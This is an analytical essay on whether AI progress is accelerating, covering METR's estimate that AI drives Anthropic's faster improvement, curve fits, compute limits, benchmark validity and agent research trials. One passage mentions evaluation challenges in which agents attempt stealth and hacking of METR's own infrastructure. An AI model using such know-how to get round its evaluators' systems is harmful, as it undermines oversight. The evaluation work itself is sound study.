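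METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is a little more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and some members of the team disagreed with it.

### How to compute the growth ratio

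METR's ratio, like Epoch AI's for April 2024, divides the growth rate after a break by the growth rate before it. Such a ratio can depend heavily on the date of the break. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic had earlier tried two breaks, in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28 that rested on a single new model. METR had a full year of results after its break, so its ratio depends much less on any one release.

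Errors in both slopes widen the interval around their ratio. Suppose the early slope is 15 ± 2 points a year and the later one is 28.5 ± 2.5. The central ratio is 1.9, but it could be as low as 1.5 (26/17) or as high as 2.4 (31/13). The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it because dividing by a small early slope inflates the ratio, and METR's interval is lopsided in the same direction. Analysts commonly estimate such an interval with a bootstrap that resamples the models.

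Because the interval starts at 1.5, ordinary scatter is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, METR also changed the statistical method, swapped benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a ratio of about 2. If time horizons doubled every four months at the old rate, they would double every 2.1 months at 1.9 times that rate, or every 1.4 to 2.7 months across the interval.

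All of those checks still assume that progress after October 2025 follows a steeper line. Toby Ord thinks the data could also reflect a one-off jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings one. Once he allows for that jump, the line is only 1.4 times as steep as the old trend. The old trend was 15.5 points a year, so growth at 1.9 times that rate adds about 29 points in a year and growth at 1.4 times adds about 22. A jump of seven points would account for the difference. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by about eight points, and the old trend explains less than three of them.

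The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may be right, but outsiders have only the published argument, which supports any figure from 1.4 to 1.9. Forecasts depend heavily on whether the scores show a steeper slope or a step, because a steeper slope keeps adding points every year and a step adds them only once unless it is repeated.

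### From faster progress to AI as the cause

METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. This rules out the simplest explanation for a lasting change of slope, which is that Anthropic began to scale up its training runs faster. Ord could still be right, because even when compute grows at a steady rate, capabilities can jump when a company trains a much larger model.

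METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, the company would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

In the simplified loop, these numbers give a product of elasticities of 1 − 1.18/1.9, or about 0.38. With METR's high figure of 3 times the old rate and the same 80% share, the product is 0.53. Both are well below 1, which agrees with the result Cunningham and colleagues reached by a different method. So Anthropic could have doubled its pace without a self-sustaining loop. The product could be higher if the newest models have not yet had their full effect on research, and it will rise if they take over more of the work.

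The public evidence for the 80% share is thin. The researchers METR interviewed said AI had greatly sped up their work, and one said colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once. 80,000 Hours adds that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

That coincidence in timing is weaker evidence than it seems. METR itself thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that in April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview to human research. If people produced the first and most visible jump, its date is not evidence that AI caused the speedup. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the faster pace, but 80,000 Hours argues that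 they cannot explain why it lasted.

### What the redactions leave unchecked

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the removed material. The full version was about 100 pages long.

As a result, outsiders cannot retrace how METR arrived at 80%, examine the figures on training compute or test its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The AECI index is also partly closed because it includes private benchmarks. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR also says that much of the undisclosed evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that researchers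 at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so full publication would have let others debate the answer but might not have settled it.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

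METR's judgment deserves some weight partly because it went against the team's expectations. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research brings diminishing returns and depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, also changed his mind after reading the study. Neither had an obvious motive to find an acceleration. But Greenblatt's change of mind is not independent confirmation, because it rests on the same study.

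### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, and its published estimates have moved closer to that level. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, but Anthropic was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

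METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. It used Anthropic's private numbers from August to calculate a ratio of 1.97, just under the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It based this claim on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

The apparent conflict may arise partly because the sources make different comparisons. METR's ratio compares progress now with progress before October 2025, while the August report, as Benzinga describes it, compares research with AI to research without it. METR's central figures give a ratio of 1.9 for the first comparison and about 1.6 for the second. A company could therefore truthfully deny that AI had doubled the speed of its research while its models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

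### Why staff polls give much larger numbers

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about 6 times for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains do not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

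The second reason would hold even if every answer were accurate. Suppose half the time in a research project goes into work that AI can speed up and the other half into waiting for experiments on a limited number of chips. If the first half becomes 6 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.71 times as fast. If the first half becomes 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of its original time, which makes it 1.85 times as fast. The doubling of the polled figure would therefore make the project only 8% faster.

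People also seem to overrate the gains. In a May survey of AI tool use by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. In the same month, a review by METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such surveys mostly record impressions, and asks Anthropic either to publish its reasoning for converting survey responses into estimates of overall progress or to have outsiders review that reasoning.

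Counts of finished work are less subjective, but they also need converting into an estimate of productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. If Claude writes more lines than a person would for the same job, the true gain is smaller. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, had estimated a speed-up of only about 1.6-fold in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

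### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's acceleration may reflect the company catching up with its competitors. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, while the field as a whole improved at the same rate as before. A company that is behind can copy what the leader has shown to work, but this becomes harder once it catches up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against competitors, and suggests that the company was either catching up or had previously tuned its models less to the tests.

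Greenblatt doubts that Naam's comparison is meaningful, and Zvi thinks Claude should be compared with earlier Claude models, since they share the same weaknesses on the index. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to undermine METR's result, but the data convinced him that the result was right. Catching up may still have contributed, since none of these replies rules that out. If it explains Anthropic's faster growth, that growth should fall back to the industry's rate now that the company has reached the front.

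More money and more staff could also have raised the pace. METR saw data on headcount and still assigned most of the acceleration to AI, but it had to leave out much of its reasoning. The study's finding on training compute doesn't rule out the effect of more spending, since a company can spend more on experiments, data and salaries without scaling up its training runs faster. Some of this spending is hard to separate from the feedback loop. If Anthropic buys more computing power so that thousands of copies of Claude can write code, the resulting progress comes from both the larger budget and AI. If revenue from better models pays for that computing power, the spending is also part of a second feedback loop.

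If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, an ordinary year afterwards would look fast. METR lists this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15.5, the same recent growth would give a ratio of about 1.5. Some evidence suggests that the effect is not large. The rate of 15.5 points a year in the Mythos Preview card equals Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier after April 2024, so Anthropic seems to have been behind its competitors but improving at about the same speed. This comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests.

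The choice of tasks is the hardest problem to resolve. AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, which are also the tasks developers can most directly train models on. Progress on them may have doubled while messier work improved less. Naam points out that OpenAI's data on real internal tasks lag behind the benchmarks and that Anthropic has released nothing comparable. METR thinks AECI may also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Mathematics scores, for example, have not started rising much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

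### Does the whole frontier show the break?

Public data show no clear break in the trend for the frontier as a whole in October 2025. The ECI frontier has kept rising at the steady 14 points a year that began with reasoning models in 2024. METR's time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, whereas a 1.9-fold acceleration from a doubling time of four months would have them doubling every 2.1 months.

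Anthropic's released models show something in between. On Epoch AI's index they gained about 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. After that they gained about 23 a year if the series ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 18 if it ends with Fable 5.1 in September, so the later rate is between 1.3 and 1.7 times the earlier one. There are too few scores to give a reliable slope, and they come partly from different editions of the index, but they fit Ord's reading at least as well as METR's.

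Zvi considers the unreleased models decisive, but public data do not include them. From the public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single step and that the pace has not changed since, but the three internal models make that much harder to argue. No other company has given outsiders comparable access, so OpenAI or Google could be accelerating in the same way without any public index showing it yet.

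The released models should soon show which reading is right. If Anthropic is gaining about 29 points a year and the rest of the field 14, its best model will pull ahead by more than seven points in six months. A lead that large would be visible even in a noisy index, unless Anthropic holds back its strongest models or its competitors speed up too.

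## The view that growth will slow

The data that support a steady trend may also fit a curve that is about to flatten. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted such a curve to METR's results in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used the 15 models that had set records on the original suite, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and concluded that growth might already have passed its fastest point.

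### Two curves that level off

Their first model is a logistic curve fitted to the 50% time horizons. Its inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer minutes each month than the month before, is 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

The two results probably differ because the teams measured error differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the sum of squared errors in minutes. Putting GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon at twice its actual length would add only 29 to that sum, while missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by just 10% would add 190. Their curve therefore follows the last few models closely, and the first five years of data have almost no effect on it.

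By this measure the logistic curve fits far better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for three reasons. The logistic curve has one more parameter. They chose its parameter values to minimise this same error, whereas METR did not fit its exponential that way. They also tested both curves on the same models they had used to fit them.

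Their second model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part is what a model can do without working through a problem step by step, and the reasoning part is what training it to work that way adds. Each part follows its own logistic curve from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The reasoning curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

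Because the parts multiply, a new one can drive growth as an old one levels off, and the product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove this for any number of evenly spaced parts. With five parts, the product's percentage growth rate starts at five times that of any single part. The rate falls by about a fifth of its initial value each time a part levels off, and growth stops after the last one. Exponential growth then continues only if there are new breakthroughs.

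Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they did not offer either curve as a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. They also wanted researchers to check which models had predicted best as new results came in.

### How the curves did in 2026

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the first curve is 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for models released on either side of that date, 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Doubling these, the curve's ceiling should be between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

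Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the curve's ceiling a month before the paper appeared. The model came out a few days after the last one in the paper's data, and AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein from early January, gave its horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. The interval around that estimate was wide enough to include the ceiling, so this result alone could not refute the curve.

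Later results exceeded the ceiling. They were measured on TH1.1, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the original suite. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives 4.8 to 5.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a lower limit of 5.3 hours, within the ceiling's range. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and GPT-6 Astra about 40. Even if METR's longest tasks took people half as long as it assumes, Astra's horizon would be more than three times the ceiling.

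The second model is harder to reject because it agrees with METR's long-run trend until about 3 July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5, with a doubling time of 207 days, gives a horizon of about 10 hours on TH1.1 in early June 2026. The reasoning part was then at half its maximum, so it could at most double the horizon, and the base part had little left to add. The ceiling is therefore around 20 hours, half of what Astra reached in September. A twofold error in the human times could explain the gap, so Astra's horizon alone isn't enough to reject the second model. But METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no sign of the predicted flattening.

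Both the exponential and the second model were too low even before their forecasts diverged. The 207-day trend gives about 8 hours for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is half of METR's lower bound for that model. Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential forecast was fragile, but it failed by predicting too little growth.

OpenAI's record of its pretraining error also conflicts with the second model. Pretraining gains resumed in 2026 after a long flat stretch, but a logistic curve can't rise again once it has flattened. The flat stretch alone would fit a base part that had levelled off. This evidence doesn't affect the more general argument that growth will stop when breakthroughs stop, but that argument gives no date.

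### Money, chips, electricity and memory

A shortage could slow progress without any warning in earlier scores, and the most obvious limit is money. If the cost of the largest training runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would grow 525-fold in five years, for example from $200 million to $105 billion. Developers could finance that only if their revenue, or investors' expectations of it, grew on a similar scale.

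Chip supply sets another limit. If past rates continue and training runs don't get longer, the share of the world's AI chips needed for one of the largest runs will double every year. A developer that uses 3% of all AI chips for a run today would need 96% of them in five years.

Electricity use depends on how fast chips become more efficient. If a watt yields 1.5 times as much computing each year, fivefold annual growth in compute requires 3.3 times as much power each year. A training run that draws 100 megawatts would then have a successor three years later that draws 3.7 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. Memory could also become scarce, because AI chips need very fast memory and only a few companies make it. A shortage of chips, power or memory would leave the other two partly idle.

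Such limits would reduce the growth of computing power, not the amount already installed. They also tend to be visible in advance, since power plants and chip factories take years to build. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress, The Indian Express reported. The finding covers only one company up to October 2026, and a fast-growing company can outbid others for scarce chips even when the industry as a whole cannot get enough.

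### What a compute slowdown does to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, convert slower growth in compute into later dates for each time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. When compute grows more slowly, a developer has both smaller training runs and fewer experiments to improve its methods. In the long run this gives a simple rule:

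future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI, whose research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will keep growing at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The 50% time horizon would then reach one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

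The delay is long because a few doublings still remain when the slowdown begins. A one-month horizon is about 6.2 doublings above GPT-5's horizon on the original suite. At 207 days per doubling, roughly 4.2 of them would be complete by the start of 2028. If the last two take until 2033, the horizon must be growing at only about a fifth of its former rate. The slowdown delays only the milestones that a model hasn't reached when it begins, and it delays the more distant ones more. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left at that point and its delay is longer.

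METR's newer results change the dates considerably. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, with a doubling time of 110 days until growth slows at the start of 2028.

| 50% horizon | No slowdown | Half the growth rate from 2028 | A fifth of the growth rate from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | September 2028 | November 2029 |
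| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | May 2029 | September 2030 | November 2034 |

On these assumptions, the slowdown comes too late to affect when AI reaches the one-month horizon, but it matters a great deal for forecasts that AI will take on projects lasting years.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but hardly in method. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the rise slowed somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers divided compute between model size and training text improved the fit to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider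 this decisive.

A bigger problem is that the rule assumes compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates. This makes it hard to explain the acceleration of 2024 and the recent one at Anthropic, since neither came from faster growth in training compute. The rule also assumes that automated researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. If they can, a compute slowdown would cause shorter delays than the table suggests, though they would still need chips for their experiments.

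### Were the gains since 2024 a one-time windfall?

Even if compute keeps growing, developers may get less from it. Since late 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they answer. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues that the growth of pretraining had stalled by then and that most of the gains since have come from using more compute to produce each answer (inference).

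Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more inference. Matching the improvement from 100 times as much inference typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on reinforcement learning. If it takes up 0.1% of a training budget, for example, increasing it 1,000-fold only doubles the total. Another 1,000-fold increase would multiply that new total by 500.

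Ord concludes that most further gains of this kind must come from longer answers. A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model, so a better model that costs 100 times as much to run may be worth using for a mathematical proof but not for routine office work. He expects the slowdown to become noticeable from 2027, so the fast growth of 2026 doesn't contradict his forecast.

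The pattern of recent gains fits part of this argument. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. But OpenAI's pretraining error fell steeply during 2026, so pretraining is contributing again, which weakens Ord's premise.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, longer answers are often a cheaper way to improve results than more reinforcement learning. But it argues that the burden may not last, because the dollar cost of a given level of capability falls so fast. It also argues that the data on reinforcement learning is thin, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. More training can also enable a model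 to solve tasks that it could not have solved before with any amount of inference.

We can use the price trend to estimate how long the burden lasts. If an advance makes an answer 100 times as expensive, and the price of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold a year, the answer returns to its old price after two years. If the price falls fivefold a year, this takes almost three. A company that can wait will therefore pay little extra, but someone who always wants the best model will keep paying more if each new advance also depends on longer answers. This is closer to the case that worries Ord.

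### The price of a completed task

The most useful figure for this dispute would be the price of a completed task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, plus the cost of checking. If the cost per attempt stays the same, doubling the success rate halves the first part of this price. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, which would cut the cost per success, before checking, by more than 60% if the cost per attempt did not change.

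Total spending, by contrast, rose. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use of AI reached $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day. The increase may come from more tasks, more expensive tasks or both, so it doesn't show that the same task now costs more. But usage can't grow by 62% a month for long, because that would be a more than 300-fold increase in a year.

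METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun compares the cost of progress by AI and by people. A model's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people are cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the six models' horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. If Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000 budget, each per cent cost about $6,700, compared with an estimated $2,500 for people. The newer models were cheaper than people at small budgets, but spending more on them brought rapidly diminishing returns. The older models were not cheaper at any budget, so the range of budgets at which AI is cheaper was growing.

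Newer models also seem to cost less for the same performance. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that, on most of the charts OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol, the models' best scores are similar to those of Anthropic's models but cost far less to reach. OpenAI chose the benchmarks, but the figures still support Epoch AI's position on the price of a given capability. OpenAI's internal spending, however, is what Ord's argument would predict for heavy users of the newest models. If costs do become the limit, METR's chart may not show it, because a high running cost does not by itself shorten a model's time horizon.

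### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also decide to slow down. In 2026, because of safety concerns, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, paused work on its most capable models again in September and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all frontier developers. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. By late November OpenAI had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra. At a doubling time of 110 days, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling, which is too little to show up in METR's measurements, and the best available models keep improving if a competitor continues. If every leading developer stopped for six months, the horizon at the end would be less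 than a third of what the trend predicts, and a curve fitted to earlier models could not have forecast the drop below trend.

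## The view that benchmark growth overstates progress on real work

Benchmark results could keep improving at their present pace while AI improves much more slowly at ordinary work. Some critics claim only that models are worse at real work than at tests, which would put their performance on real work a fixed number of doublings behind. Others claim that models are also improving more slowly at real work, so the lag grows every year and no fixed adjustment can correct a forecast based on METR's chart. Most objections to the tests concern the size of the lag, while OpenAI's records of its own agents' work give some evidence on whether it is growing.

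### Tidy tasks and messy work

When METR introduced its method, it listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, so the tasks rarely involve open-ended goals or value judgments. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a scarce resource or penalize a single mistake, and the environment hardly changes unless the model acts. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many of the tasks are so unrealistic that even the 80% horizons are easy to overinterpret.

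METR also broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes people a minute or longer. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin sees a strong case for treating this as METR's main result, since the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

Kwa and colleagues replied in the study that success rates on the messier half of the tasks had risen at a similar pace to those on the tidier half, and showed no sign of a plateau. This is a good answer to the claim that progress happens only on tidy tasks, but a weaker one for work that no computer can score, because even the messiest tasks in the suite were scored automatically.

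Developers may also train their models on tasks like METR's. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the leading models of 2025. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and most of the tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could therefore generate or buy similar training examples.

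Witkin suspects that models have also seen some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's study and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models may not have memorised the public solutions, so these figures show a risk of inflated scores but not the size of any inflation. Memorised answers would make the trend steeper only if newer models had memorised more of them than older ones, which is possible because developers keep training on more text. TH1.1 did not remove the problem, since it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks.

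### The people behind the human times

The HCAST times come from 140 engineers, whom METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional networks. Each task's time is based on only about three successful attempts, on average. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from such a small, closely connected group to all software engineers. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, which rewards slow work.

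The bonuses gave people a reason to work fast, though a weaker one if they had no chance of finishing first. Everyone who completed a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received an additional bonus of the full rate times that average. If a task takes four hours on average and pays $75 an hour, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $225 in wages and $450 in bonuses, a total of $675. Someone who stretches the same task to six hours earns $600 in total.

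METR gives the same defence as for other errors in the human times, that they barely affect the growth rate unless they grow or shrink with task length. Recruiting through personal contacts might make all the times too short or too long, but it would not by itself make progress look exponential.

The engineers' unfamiliarity with the code is a bigger problem for anyone applying the horizon to a job. If newcomers generally take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as they did on METR's own software, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon corresponds to 2.2 to 8 hours of work for an employee who knows the code. METR's researchers also accept that top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

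### Does a task's length measure its difficulty?

Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty. *The latest AI scaling graph*, which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, calls it arbitrary. The time someone needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on what the person already knows. The essay suggests that one could assemble two sets of such tasks on which GPT-4 would score 50%, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes would then reflect METR's choice of tasks. Songwriting has no natural place on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

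Human time works as a measure on average across METR's suite, even though it is poor for individual tasks. The objection has some force for GPT-4, whose horizon lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. It only slightly weakens the evidence for the growth METR measured, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which do not use human times, closely matched METR's horizons.

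It is hard to say what METR's tasks represent, because they were not drawn from a known population in the way that an opinion poll's respondents are drawn from a country's voters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR updated the tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria" and that the new suite probably reflects a slightly different trend. METR's margins of error therefore describe how much the results would vary with other tasks of the same kind. They don't apply to software work in general, let alone to office work.

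Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that billions of people still write their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write and models passed short writing tests years ago. People may be underusing AI, but the essay focuses mainly on limits in what the systems can do. One likely cause is that models lack context. The writer of an email knows the recipient, the history of the matter and what to leave unsaid, and explaining all this to a model can take longer than writing the email. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so its time horizon does not account for the time spent explaining a task.

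Marcus also warned in 2025 that software might be a special case, because developers can produce checked training examples for it more easily than for other subjects. A year later, he made the same point about Claude Mythos Preview and added that nobody had data on success rates of 95% or 99%, which many jobs require.

### What happened when developers used AI

METR's best-known evidence for the critics' view is a 2025 randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had shortened their time by 20%.

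The result is consistent with the time horizons of that period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, had a horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take someone new to the code. If people who know the code are 5 to 18 times faster, that horizon would be 3 to 12 minutes for them. Most of the tasks in the trial were longer, so the developers often had to check and repair what the model had written.

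METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the slowdown applies only to models from early 2025. Data from a follow-up study suggest that later models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to do it without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 2.5 hours in ten, or 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the trial covers seven hours of work and finds a saving of one hour, or 14%. Because withholding such tasks lowers the measured saving, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data showed.

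Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task ambiguous. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks has spent an average of 40 minutes per task, though each took two hours from start to finish. The 19% slowdown therefore no longer applies to current models, and the follow-up trial does not provide a reliable figure to replace it.

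Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project would use. METR wrote in a March 2026 note that many fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the project's official code. Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases their writers thought of, not whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project or will be easy to change later.

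Even a moderate rejection rate has a large effect on the horizon. If maintainers rejected a quarter of passing solutions at every task length, two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts would have to pass the tests for half to be acceptable. Given the slope of its curve, about 0.58, the model reaches that pass rate only on tasks about 30% as long as its published 50% horizon. It would have no 80% horizon, because maintainers would accept only 75% of its solutions even if all of them passed the tests. A constant rejection rate would leave the doubling time of the 50% horizon unchanged, and if the rate fell over time, real progress would be faster than the benchmark trend. The calculation also treats every rejection as final, although human contributors routinely revise their code after a review.

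### Research that depends on judgment

The gap between test results and useful work seems widest on tasks that require judgment. Models did worse than people on Kinniment and colleagues' judgment tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly describes agents as significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would act. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight.

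On a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents could nevertheless recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR thinks some of these tasks would take people weeks. The original program defines exactly what the copy has to do, whereas an agent working out how to imitate sunlight has to decide for itself what a good result would be.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* goes further by testing agents on whole research projects. In what they call shadow evaluations, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. They then gave AI agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The original researchers reviewed the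 papers that the agents wrote and rejected both.

The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers found a weakness, they added a caveat to the paper instead of looking for a new approach. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

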